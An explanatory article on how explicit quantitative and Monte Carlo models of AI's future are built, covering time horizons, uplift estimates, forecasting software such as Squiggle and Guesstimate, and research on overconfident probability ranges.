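# Quantitative and Monte Carlo models of AI's future: how they are built, how they go wrong and what they are worth

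## What is an explicit quantitative model of AI's future?

An explicit quantitative model of AI's future is a calculation that turns written assumptions about AI into a forecast. The modeller estimates uncertain quantities, such as how fast companies add computing power, writes formulas that connect them, and has a computer calculate the result, usually thousands of times with different values each time. The output may be the year in which AI takes over programming at a leading company, or the probability of a catastrophe. Researchers have built a handful of well-known models of this kind since 2020, first at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and later at the small nonprofits Epoch AI, the AI Futures Project, and METR, which measures what AI systems can do.

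Most forecasts of AI are simply statements, such as "AGI by 2035", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means roughly an AI that can do almost everything people can. Such statements may be well informed, but they give outsiders little to examine. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. A machine that beats people at every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap is hard to defend, and the answers don't show which belief produced it.

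A derived forecast includes the calculation that produced it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. It forecasts when a leading AI company will have an Automated Coder, meaning that the company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The calculation uses three inputs, which Daniel Kokotajlo supplied in August 2026. He put the current uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the company's programmers, at 2x. He guessed that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20x. An uplift of 1x would mean that AI gives no help, and he estimated that the part above 1x doubles every five months. That part must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months, so the forecast date is May 2028.

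An explicit model lets people who disagree with a forecast identify which assumption they dispute. Kokotajlo chose the five-month figure partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. Surveys of staff at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, suggested about 3.5 months, and putting 3.5 into the same formula gives November 2027. The AI Futures Project gives this openness as a main reason for modelling. It also admits that only some of the numbers in its larger model rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Writing these guesses down does not make them more accurate, but it lets other people replace them.

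### Distributions and Monte Carlo simulation

Since nobody knows the inputs exactly, modellers usually give each one a distribution, which states how probable each possible value is. Suppose a woman wants to estimate how long it will take to pack up her flat. She expects to fill about 60 boxes, with a range of 40 to 90, and to spend about 10 minutes on each, with a range of 5 to 20. If she means that each value has a 5% chance of falling below its range and a 5% chance of falling above it, then these are 90% ranges, running from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

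Multiplying her best guesses gives 600 minutes, or 10 hours. To find out how wrong that might be, she can run a Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, the computer randomly draws a number of boxes and a number of minutes per box from the two distributions and multiplies them. One run might give 52 boxes at 14 minutes each, about 12 hours, and the next 71 boxes at 7 minutes each, a little over 8 hours. After ten thousand runs, the results form a distribution of total times.

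The shape of that distribution depends on the shapes she chose for the inputs. A common choice for positive quantities is the lognormal distribution, in which the quantity's logarithm follows a bell curve, so the quantity is as likely to be less than half its middle value as more than twice it. With lognormal inputs, the median is 10 hours, meaning that half the runs come out below that. The mean, or average, is 11.3 hours, because a few very long packing days pull it up. The mode, the single most likely value, is just under 8. The 90% range runs from about 4.5 to 22 hours. She could describe the same forecast as "about 8 hours" or "about 11", depending on whether she reports the mode or the mean.

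Forecasts of AI are skewed in the same direction, and much more strongly. Eli Lifland and his colleagues each published a distribution for the arrival of the Automated Coder. Lifland's has a 10th percentile of June 2027, a median of January 2030 and a 90th percentile of October 2070, so the 90th percentile is about four decades after the median, while the 10th is only about two and a half years before it. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project attributed the long tail partly to slower growth in computing power and staff in the later years of its model, which means that a run that misses the early dates can take a long time to reach the milestone. The mean is not very informative for a distribution this skewed, and it does not exist if some runs never reach the milestone, so modellers of AI mostly report medians.

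### Time horizon, effective compute and uplift

Forecasting AI progress requires a scale, and percentage test scores make a poor one because they stop at 100. METR's alternative, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is the time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and records how long they need. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time those professionals needed. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is shorter.

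A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the AI works. On tasks it completes, the AI is typically several times faster than a person. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the AI can do any two-hour job, because the tasks are self-contained, can be scored by a program, and come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR likens the human timings to those of a new hire who does not yet know the project.

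Forecasters like the measure because hours are easy to understand and its growth has been regular. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) notes that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. In January 2026 she used that trend to forecast the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. By early March Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. METR's next update was *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In a news report, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) writes that the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles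 roughly every 3.6 months.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for errors in the human timings changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The strongest criticism is that benchmark-based horizons overstate how well AIs do real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's own measurements of AI on internal tasks, at 80% success, and found the estimates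 33 and 41 times too long. A modeller who uses time horizon has to guess separately how it converts into useful labour, and that guess can be badly wrong even if the trend is right.

Effective compute measures what goes into an AI system, as the amount of computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A method that reaches the same ability with half the computation counts as a doubling of efficiency. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), lists 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations for training GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, a 67-fold rise before any gain in efficiency. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, by Thomas Kwa, assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and that efficiency was improving 5-fold a year in early 2026, which together give a 13-fold annual rise in effective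 compute. The measure combines hardware and algorithmic progress in one number, and chip purchases are easier to project than inventions. Its weakness is that "the same ability" has to be defined by some other yardstick. The AI Futures Project has come to doubt that a single number for training computation can determine ability, and its website now shows an index of benchmark results from Epoch AI by default.

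Uplift comes closest to what many forecasts are about, since an AI that speeds up AI research brings the next AI sooner, but it is hard to measure. Lifland and colleagues cite a METR study that found 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. They also cite an internal Anthropic survey from April 2026 in which staff estimated 4x on average. In a more recent METR pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people sped up a piece of training code with one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6. That is a 1.8x gain of one model over another, not a direct measure of the gain over working without AI. Forecasters use uplift despite the poor data because they have a better idea of what uplift an Automated Coder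 would bring than of what time horizon it would have, and it is not clear that any finite horizon would be enough.

### What people use the models for

Most models estimate when AI will reach some milestone. Some estimate how fast AI would improve afterwards, a phase called takeoff. In December 2025, for example, the AI Futures Model, with Lifland's inputs, gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder milestone within a year. Other models estimate the probability of a catastrophe by multiplying chances along a chain of events. A model can also help to judge an action, such as a grant for safety research or a limit on computing power. In 2026 the AI Futures Project added an explicit simulation of the leading company's training run to its model, and can now estimate how limits on computing power would slow development.

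The main models are listed below by date. The median years for the Cotra, Davidson and Epoch AI models are those the AI Futures Project reports.

- 2020: Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a human brain, and gave a median of 2050 for AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.
- 2021 to 2022: Joseph Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six conditions to estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, at first about 5% and later more than 10%.
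- 2023: Tom Davidson's takeoff model added the automation of AI research to Cotra's approach and pointed to AGI in 2040.
- 2025: Epoch AI's GATE tied AI progress to the wider economy, and with its median inputs pointed to 2034.
- April 2025: the timelines forecast behind *AI 2027* extended METR's time horizons to a Superhuman Coder, a milestone somewhat more demanding than the Automated Coder, with medians of 2027 to 2028.
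- December 2025: the AI Futures Model, with 33 inputs, gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder under Lifland's settings.
- February 2026: Kwa's model, with eight inputs, put the automation of 99% of AI research and development in 2032.

The years belong to different milestones, so 2050 and 2032 are not rival answers to one question.

### Where errors enter

A model can go wrong in its inputs, in its structure, or in the reporting of its result. In the three-input forecast, changing only the uplift in August 2026 can move the arrival of the Automated Coder by 20 months. The forecast date is May 2029 if the uplift was 1.2x, the top of the range in the METR study, and September 2027 if it was the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported.

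Structural errors are harder to notice because they are in the formulas, which a simulation that varies only the inputs does not test. The model behind *AI 2027* contained an unrecognized assumption that if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, software would permanently improve twice as fast, as though ideas never became harder to find. The AI Futures Project later corrected this and also lowered its estimates of how much AI helps before the Superhuman Coder arrives. Together, the two changes moved the forecast date back by about two years.

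Even the modellers may be unable to tell whether an error came from their inputs or their formulas. By November 2026, on one reading of a METR estimate, AI was speeding up overall progress at Anthropic by 1.7x. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that under even their most aggressive distribution, less than three months old, the probability of this was below 4%. They looked for the cause in both the inputs and the formulas but reached no firm conclusion. They still changed their forecast, and all of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly an AI that a company would choose over the best human research team in the world.

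A forecast can be misreported even when the model is sound. The year in the title of *AI 2027* was a mode, the most likely year. Scott Alexander, one of its authors, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028 and that other members of the team had later medians. A reader who compares 2027 with a median published afterwards will mistake the gap between mode and median for a change of mind. News coverage of the group's revised dates caused enough confusion that in January 2026 the group published a clarification and, as Longterm Wiki records, switched its website's default inputs from Lifland's to Kokotajlo's. It also matters whether a published date is the model's output or the modeller's own view. In December 2025 Lifland's model run gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, but his considered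 forecast, which allowed for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data, was mid-2032.

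## How is such a model built, and with what software?

The three-input forecast of the Automated Coder is a convenient model to take apart, because all of it fits into one formula. With a constant doubling time, the wait until the milestone is:

months = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

The division gives the factor by which the gain from AI still has to grow, and the logarithm converts that factor into a number of doublings. Kokotajlo's medians again give about 21 months and a date of May 2028.

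Even this formula is easy to get wrong. A modeller who forgot to subtract 1 and extrapolated uplift itself would count only log₂(20 ÷ 2), or 3.3 doublings, and get January 2028, and nobody could spot the error from the date alone.

Choosing the target also takes some judgement. In the full AI Futures Model, the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of about 32x in the median case. Lifland and colleagues expect the true figure to be a little lower, because the full model does not account for companies using AI on coding tasks that people do more efficiently. With a target of 32x, the date would be September 2028.

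### From three numbers to a distribution

A simulation needs a range for each input. The ranges below are invented for illustration, and only their midpoints are Kokotajlo's. Suppose that the excess over 1 is now between 0.5 and 2, which means an uplift of 1.5x to 3x. Suppose also that it has to reach between 9.5 and 38, and that it doubles every 3 to 8.3 months. All three are 90% ranges of lognormal distributions. (The evidence for the 2x is disputed, and a range that took in every study of it would be wider.)

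In Squiggle, a small programming language for estimates of this kind, the whole model takes six lines:

```
excessNow = 0.5 to 2
excessTarget = 9.5 to 38
doublingTime = 3 to 8.3
doublings = log(excessTarget / excessNow, 2)
months = doublingTime * doublings
[quantile(months, 0.05), median(months), quantile(months, 0.95)]
```

In Squiggle, "3 to 8.3" is shorthand for a lognormal distribution with its 5th percentile at 3 and its 95th at 8.3, according to *Dist*, the reference page for distributions.

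One run might draw a present excess of 0.8, a target of 25 and a doubling time of 6 months. Reaching the target then takes almost five doublings, until February 2029. The next run might draw an excess of 1.4, a target of 14 and a doubling time of 4 months, which takes 3.3 doublings, until September 2027. After many runs, the median is about 21 months and the 90% range is about 11 to 38 months, or July 2027 to October 2029.

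Kokotajlo's published forecast is wider than this. Its 10th percentile is January 2027, five months after publication, and its 90th is April 2030. He took the forecast mainly from the full model, not the short formula.

PetroWiki's *Challenges with probabilistic models* gives a rule engineers use to check Monte Carlo models, that each run should be something that could plausibly happen. Making the ranges above much wider would break this rule. If a run drew a present uplift higher than the target, the logarithm would be negative and the model would put the Automated Coder's arrival in the past. With the ranges given here that happens in fewer than one run in a million, but the program would not report these impossible runs, and they would pull the median down.

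### How many runs are enough?

Running the same code twice usually gives slightly different answers, because the computer draws different random numbers each time. This sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so a hundred times as many runs cut it to a tenth. In the example, 1,000 runs put the median within about 0.3 months of its true value two times out of three, and 100,000 runs put it within about a day. The ends of the range are less certain because few runs land there. With 1,000 runs, the 95th percentile is typically off by 0.9 months.

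Squiggle's online editor does 1,000 runs by default, according to *Announcing Squiggle Hub*. Guesstimate, a similar tool, does 5,000, according to its documentation page *Monte Carlo Simulations*. Epoch AI used 10,000 for its public version of Tom Davidson's takeoff model, described in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Any of these is plenty for a forecast like the one above, because changing the doubling time from 5 months to 3.5 moves the date by more than six months, about twenty times the sampling error of the median at 1,000 runs.

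A simulation can greatly underestimate the mean of a very wide distribution. *Added select bugs to documentation*, an early list of known faults in the Squiggle language, gives the example of a range of 5 to 50,333,333. A lognormal distribution with those ends has a median near 16,000 and a mean of about 2.6 billion. Half of that mean comes from values so large that they turn up about once in two million runs, so a simulation of 1,000 runs will almost always miss them and give a mean that is far too low. The same problem can arise when averaging over a rare catastrophe, and the remedy is to calculate the mean by formula where one exists.

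### Choosing the software

Most people already have software that can run the example. In Excel, the function RAND() returns a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, as Microsoft's *Introduction to Monte Carlo simulation in Excel* explains. The formula LOGNORM.INV(RAND(), LN(5), 0.31) turns that number into a doubling time, so 0.05 becomes 3 months, 0.5 becomes 5 and 0.95 becomes 8.3. Each run takes one row, with three such cells and one for the result, and a thousand copies of the row make a simulation. Anyone can click on a cell and see the arithmetic, but the formulas refer to cells by address, so a reader has to work out what C2 stands for, and a slip in one copied row is hard to spot.

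Commercial add-ins make the copied rows unnecessary. With @RISK, the user enters a distribution directly in an Excel cell and the program samples from it. Its vendor, Lumivero, gives the example of a project that takes at least four months, most likely six and at most ten. This is a triangular distribution, which rises in a straight line to the most likely value and falls in a straight line to the maximum. Thomas Kwa also used triangular distributions for the inputs of METR's eight-input model. They are easy to explain, but they rule out values beyond the minimum and maximum, so no run in Lumivero's example can take eleven months. Analytica, another commercial program, displays a model as a diagram of linked boxes, which suits readers who want to see the structure before the numbers.

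These programs cost money, which is one reason Squiggle's developers gave for writing their own. *Squiggle Early Access* argues that outsiders cannot easily audit a model if they need expensive software to run it. The developers' nonprofit, the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), maintains two free tools.

Guesstimate, the older of the two, is a spreadsheet in which a cell can hold a range instead of a number. It needs no programming, but the user has to know what a range means. The ends of a lognormal range are the 5th and 95th percentiles, according to Guesstimate's *Input Types*, whereas the ends of a uniform range, in which all values are equally likely, are the minimum and maximum. Mistakenly entering the doubling time of 3 to 8.3 months as uniform raises the median wait in the example from about 21 months to about 23.

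Squiggle replaces the cells with text, which makes it easier to see what changed between versions and works better for large models. The website Squiggle Hub lets people publish their models, with comments beside each variable. However, the code doesn't always show how the computer samples a variable, and this can change the result. *FOLK WISDOM*, a set of notes on a version written in the language C, gives a puzzle in which a is 1 to 10, b is 2 × a, and c is b ÷ a. If the computer draws a once per run, c is always 2. If it draws a afresh each time the letter appears, c ranges from about 0.4 to about 10. The three lines don't specify which is meant. Squiggle now stores distributions as lists of samples by default, and a model that reuses the same list gets 2, but a modeller who moves between tools should test this on a small case. The example above avoids the problem because each input appears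 only once in the formula.

Squiggle's developers told early readers not to use it for a nuclear power plant and to check important numbers with other software. Squiggle's *Introduction* still lists probable mathematical bugs and slowness on large models among its weaknesses. *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* (Gooen, 2026) announced that the institute behind Squiggle will keep Guesstimate and Squiggle Hub running but will develop no new software. Ozzie Gooen, who founded the institute, has left for Google DeepMind.

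Python, a general programming language, takes more work for a six-line model but much less for a complicated one. *Squigglepy*, a free add-on, lets Python users write ranges as they would in Squiggle. Most large models of AI's future need something like Python because they contain feedback loops. When AI speeds up the research that improves AI, there is usually no formula for the final date, so each run has to step forward through time and update every quantity at each step.

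All of these tools start from beliefs that the modeller already holds. Languages such as Stan instead infer beliefs from data. Given dated uplift measurements and their likely errors, Stan would return a distribution of the doubling times that fit them, which the model could use as an input. *What is estimational programming?* describes the difference as updating beliefs versus writing them down. Squiggle cannot do this kind of inference. That has mattered little for AI forecasting so far, because there are few uplift measurements to fit, but it will matter more as the data accumulate.

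### Models written by AI

A person who can describe a model in words no longer has to program it. Lifland and colleagues describe their online calculator for the three-input forecast as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI wrote the code from plain-language instructions. QURI's tool Squiggle AI now uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models to write Squiggle code on request. When QURI first released the tool, with an older Claude model, its developers warned that the ranges were often much too narrow and that repeating a request could give very different results. They advised users to generate several versions and then put in their own numbers.

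Current AI systems can write a model as small as the example without special help. They can also give an estimate directly, so it is less obvious what the model adds. *Enhancing Mathematical Modeling with LLMs* acknowledges that these informal estimates are often surprisingly good and uses them as the baseline a formal model has to improve on. A formal model handles complicated calculations better. Readers can also inspect its workings, which seems the more important advantage when nobody can check the forecast against the facts for years.

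A user who cannot read the code can still test it. Entering Kokotajlo's three medians as single numbers should give 21 months, and a result of 17 would mean that the code omits the subtraction. Setting the target equal to the present uplift should give zero, and doubling the doubling time should double the answer. Such tests catch arithmetic mistakes, but not a wrong assumption that the user shares with the AI.

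### What outsiders can check

Several groups have put their models online with settings that visitors can change. On the AI Futures Model's website, a visitor can replace the authors' guesses, choose how to set the computing power an Automated Coder would need, and open each author's dated forecast. A reader who thinks uplift is 1.5x can see within a minute how much that changes the model's forecast.

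Epoch AI offers a similar playground for GATE, its model of AI and the economy, with two cautions. The outputs show what follows if the chosen inputs and formulas are right, and Epoch AI does not present them as its own forecasts. Some settings also produce numerical errors, because GATE has many parameters and the software does not always find the optimal solution it searches for. Epoch AI suggests changing the inputs slightly when a result looks odd. A large jump in the output after a tiny change points to a failed search rather than a real economic effect.

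An outsider can test a model's inputs by moving its sliders, but needs the code to check most of its formulas. Until August 2026, for example, the AI Futures Model assumed that AI was currently progressing at the speed it would have with human researchers alone. This assumption made the simulation easier and was once nearly true, but as AI began to speed up research, it made the model's forecast of the Automated Coder too early. No slider setting would have revealed the problem. Lifland and colleagues found it themselves and changed the code.

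Published code can still be hard to read. Epoch AI put the inputs to Davidson's takeoff model in a public spreadsheet that anyone could copy, alter and feed back into the Python program, but the notes to Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model* advised visitors not to look at the code until someone had cleaned it up. Kwa, who had summarised the AI Futures Model and found it very complex, wrote his own smaller model in about 15 hours. He published it as a notebook, which holds the code and its charts together so that a reader can rerun the analysis one step at a time. Because his simpler model does not treat the judgement to choose good experiments as a skill separate from coding, he does not use it to forecast takeoff.

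To reproduce the numbers exactly, an outsider also needs the input values, the software version and the random seed, a starting number that fixes the sequence of draws. Without the seed, the results should still agree to within sampling error, and a larger gap means something else differs.

Someone also has to check the model. AI 2027 offered $100 to anyone who found an error in it, and at least $250 to anyone who changed the team's mind on an important forecast. Outsiders who reviewed the open code of its timelines model found bugs.

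## Where do the input numbers come from, and how wide should the ranges be?

The three inputs to Kokotajlo's forecast have different origins. Researchers have tried to measure the present uplift. The doubling time combines a trend in staff surveys with Kokotajlo's own adjustment. The 20x target for the Automated Coder is a guess, because nobody has seen one yet, and a reviewer can't tell whether it is right by checking the code.

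What a range has to cover depends on where the number comes from. The range for a measurement has to cover bias as well as sampling error. The range for a trend has to cover the chance that the trend changes, as when growth in time horizons sped up in 2026. The scatter of past points around a fitted line does not show how likely such a change is. The range for a guess can only reflect the forecaster's own uncertainty.

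Many published inputs mix these origins. Thomas Kwa describes the inputs to METR's eight-input model as educated guesses, based on other forecasting models and on asking around. The model's growth rate for computing power matches Epoch AI's estimates for the next few years, but its speed of automation has much less support. Kwa uses a range of 4.5-fold to 67-fold for the efficiency gain needed to raise the share of research tasks that AI automates from half to 73%, and notes that his colleague David Rein would start the range at about 8-fold. Because modelers borrow inputs from one another, two models that agree on a date may both depend on the same guess.

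### Choosing a distribution

With a range of 3 to 8.3 months for the doubling time, the probability of a value of 10 months depends on the shape of the distribution the modeller chooses.

| Shape | Meaning of 3 and 8.3 | Median (months) | Chance of more than 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | minimum and maximum | 5.7 | 0 |
| Triangular, peak at 5 | minimum and maximum | 5.3 | 0 |
| Normal | 5th and 95th percentiles | 5.7 | 0.3% |
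| Lognormal | 5th and 95th percentiles | 5.0 | 1.2% |
| Metalog, median set to 4 | 5th and 95th percentiles | 4.0 | 2.6% |

A uniform distribution can make 8.2 months as likely as 5 while ruling out 8.4. It suits a quantity that has hard limits and is equally likely to fall anywhere between them, but such quantities are rare in AI forecasting.

A triangular distribution has hard limits too, and the lowest and highest values people name are seldom the true limits. A modeller who enters the ends of a 90% range of 3 to 8.3 as the triangle's minimum and maximum gets a 90% range of about 3.7 to 7.4. In Kwa's model, the uplift in January 2026 lies between 1.33x and 2x, so no run can start from 2.1x.

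The normal distribution, or bell curve, suits the sum of many small independent errors, such as the average of a large survey. It has no lower limit, so about one run in 4,400 would draw a negative doubling time from the range above. With a wider range of 1 to 15 months, 3% of runs would draw one. A negative doubling time means that uplift is shrinking, and the formula then puts the Automated Coder's arrival in the past.

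A lognormal distribution cannot go below zero, so it is a sensible default for doubling times and for the part of uplift above 1x, but it is wrong for a company's staff growth, which can be negative. A lognormal also puts the median at the geometric midpoint of the range, even if the forecaster would put it elsewhere.

A beta distribution suits shares and probabilities because it stays between 0 and 1. Kwa's uplift of 1.33x to 2x comes from assuming that AI could automate 25% to 50% of the work. A beta distribution with parameters 15 and 25 has a 90% range of roughly 25% to 50%. It represents the beliefs of someone who started with no opinion and then saw AI complete 14 of 38 randomly chosen tasks. Unlike the triangle, it leaves about a 5% chance that the uplift is above 2x.

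The metalog, which the decision analyst Thomas Keelin introduced in 2016, is a flexible family of curves that can pass through percentiles the forecaster supplies. This helps with forecasts like Lifland's for the Automated Coder, which has a 10th percentile 10 months after August 2026 and a median 41 months after. A lognormal through those two points puts the 90th percentile in 2040, but Lifland's is in 2070. A metalog can match all three, although some combinations of percentiles give no valid curve, and the formula still determines how long the tail is beyond the last percentile.

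### Why ranges come out too narrow

Width usually matters more than shape, and people make their ranges too narrow. In the classic experiment, published in 1982 as *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors*, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students, most of them at Harvard Business School, to estimate quantities such as the number of eggs produced in the United States in 1965. For each quantity the students gave a median, two quartiles and an extreme low and high value, such as the 1st and 99th percentiles. At most about 20 of 1,000 true answers should have fallen outside the extremes, but 426 did.

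In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004), Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman studied why people's ranges miss the true answer too often. They asked people for 80% ranges on questions such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. Ranges that vary randomly in width will miss too often even if their average width is right, so Soll and Klayman separated that effect from the effect of ranges being too narrow on average. Narrowness was the main cause, and some ranges were only 40% as wide as they needed to be.

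Knowing the subject doesn't stop people from giving ranges that are too narrow. Craig McKenzie, Michael Liersch and Ilan Yaniv (2008) asked IT professionals and students at a university about both the IT industry and the university. Each group's ranges for the subject it knew were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower, so they contained the true answer about as often as the other group's ranges did. Forecasts, which are closer to the AI case, look no better. Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey (2013) collected 80% ranges for stock market returns from American finance executives over about a decade, and the actual return fell inside them 36% of the time. Several inputs to the *AI 2027* timelines model had no range at all, which is the extreme case of a narrow range.

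People also shift their estimates towards numbers they have already seen. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1974 demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65. This anchoring effect has held up much better than many findings in psychology. The Many Labs project (2014) reproduced it with other questions across 36 samples. Visitors to an online AI model see the modellers' inputs before choosing their own, so they will probably not move the sliders far enough.

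For a long time psychologists also blamed anchoring for narrow ranges, thinking that people start from their best guess and adjust too little. The evidence for this explanation is weaker. Richard Block and David Harper (1991) found that people who first wrote down their own best guess gave better ranges than people who did not, and Soll and Klayman's results support the same conclusion.

### Ways to widen them

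The easiest remedy is to split the question. Soll and Klayman found that people did worst when asked for a range in one go. They did better when asked separately for a value they were 90% sure the answer exceeded and one they were 90% sure it fell below, perhaps because each question prompts them to look for different evidence. Adding a question about the median helped further. Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) asked epidemiologists and ecologists for a low value, a high value and a best guess, and only then how confident they were in the range. When those ranges were rescaled to 80% confidence, they contained the truth 68% of the time.

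Training helps if it includes feedback. When Alpert and Raiffa showed later groups their results and tested them again, the share of true answers that fell outside the groups' extreme estimates dropped from 34% to 19%, which is still far too high. Weather forecasters, who learn every day whether they were right, do much better. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found in the 1970s that forecasters' 75% ranges for temperature contained the actual temperature about three times in four. Someone forecasting AI will see the Automated Coder arrive once at most, so they have to practise on questions that resolve sooner, such as the time horizon of the next model.

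Another approach is to ignore the details of the case and look at how a group of similar cases, which forecasters call a reference class, turned out. In a study by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross (1994), students predicted that they would finish their theses in 34 days on average, or 49 if everything went as badly as possible, but they took 55. Their classmates' records would have been a better guide than their own worst-case estimates. There are few good reference classes for AI, because nothing has yet automated a whole profession of researchers, but one is past changes in the speed of a trend.

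The last resort is to stretch the range mechanically. Making the doubling-time range twice as wide on a logarithmic scale gives 1.8 to 13.8 months. The median wait for the Automated Coder stays at 21 months, but its 90% range widens from 11–38 months to 7–61 months. A fixed factor stretches a careful forecaster's range as much as a careless one's, so it is better to base the factor on the forecaster's own record where there is one.

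### Uplift, from 1.04x to 12x

Estimates of how much AI speeds up technical work differ more than tenfold, largely because they measure different things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt, separates several meanings of a speed-up. One, which Greenblatt calls serial labour acceleration, is how many times faster a company's staff would have to work, without AI, to leave the company as well off as it is now. Another is how many times more staff it would need, which is a larger number because people get in each other's way. A third is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. This is often larger too, since people take on some jobs only because AI has made them quick.

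METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how AI affected both the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent said AI made their tasks 3x faster, but median answers to three questions about value ranged from 1.4x to 2x. METR illustrates the difference with a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard, which saves a lot of time on something the project barely needed. Seven respondents answered 10x or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

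The median respondent in that survey recalled an uplift of 1.3x in March 2025 and reported 2x a year later, so the part above 1x doubled about every seven months. Their forecast of 2.5x for March 2027 implies a doubling time of 20 months. Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months is shorter than both.

The highest figure comes from informal Slack polls at Anthropic, in which staff picked an emoji to show how much the latest model sped up their own work. The answers reached 12x in October, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which treats them as very loose evidence. Earlier that year, METR had criticised another Anthropic survey, of 16 people, for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. METR also said Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

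OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) asked researchers what they would sacrifice to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, according to Tadepalli's *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). Tadepalli turns these answers into an uplift with Greenblatt's formula, in which research output is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If losing 30% of compute exactly cancels the gain from AI, the gain is (1 ÷ 0.7)^(0.45 ÷ 0.55), or about 1.3x. The headcount answer also gives about 1.3x, if quadrupling a team's size is worth the same as doubling its speed.

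The 12x figure looks strange when the same formula is run in reverse, because it implies that Anthropic would rather lose 95% of its computing power for experiments than lose its AI models. Tadepalli doubts that its researchers would accept even the trade implied by 7x. He suspects that asking people for a multiple leads them to give large answers, and that few of those who said 12x would have said they were 1,100% more productive.

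But 1.3x is too low to use as the present uplift, because it compares two generations of AI. If GPT-5.2 already gave Kwa's January 2026 range of 1.33x to 2x, and the gains multiply, the total is 1.7x to 2.6x. Greenblatt also considers exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, in either order, which would change the 1.3x to anywhere from 1.2x to 2.3x.

The estimates also depend on who takes part. About 2% of the people METR emailed took its survey, and heavy users of AI reported larger gains. In METR's developer experiment, selection instead pushed the estimates down, because some keen AI users refused to take part. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for developers who had taken part before and by 4% for new recruits, the source of the 1.2x and 1.04x. Both confidence intervals include no gain, and the first extends to about 1.6x. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We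 are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, add that a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour changed who signed up, and that the timings were unreliable for people who ran several AI agents at once.

An experiment still has an advantage over a survey because it can measure AI's effect on speed without relying on people's own estimates. In METR's first study, in early 2025, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about as much.

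Two estimates don't rely on asking people. Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and nothing else sped up, a standard economic formula gives an overall speedup of 8^0.5, or 2.8x. Kwa settles on about 2.5x because AI-written code may be wordier or less useful, and thinks a figure below 2x is unlikely.

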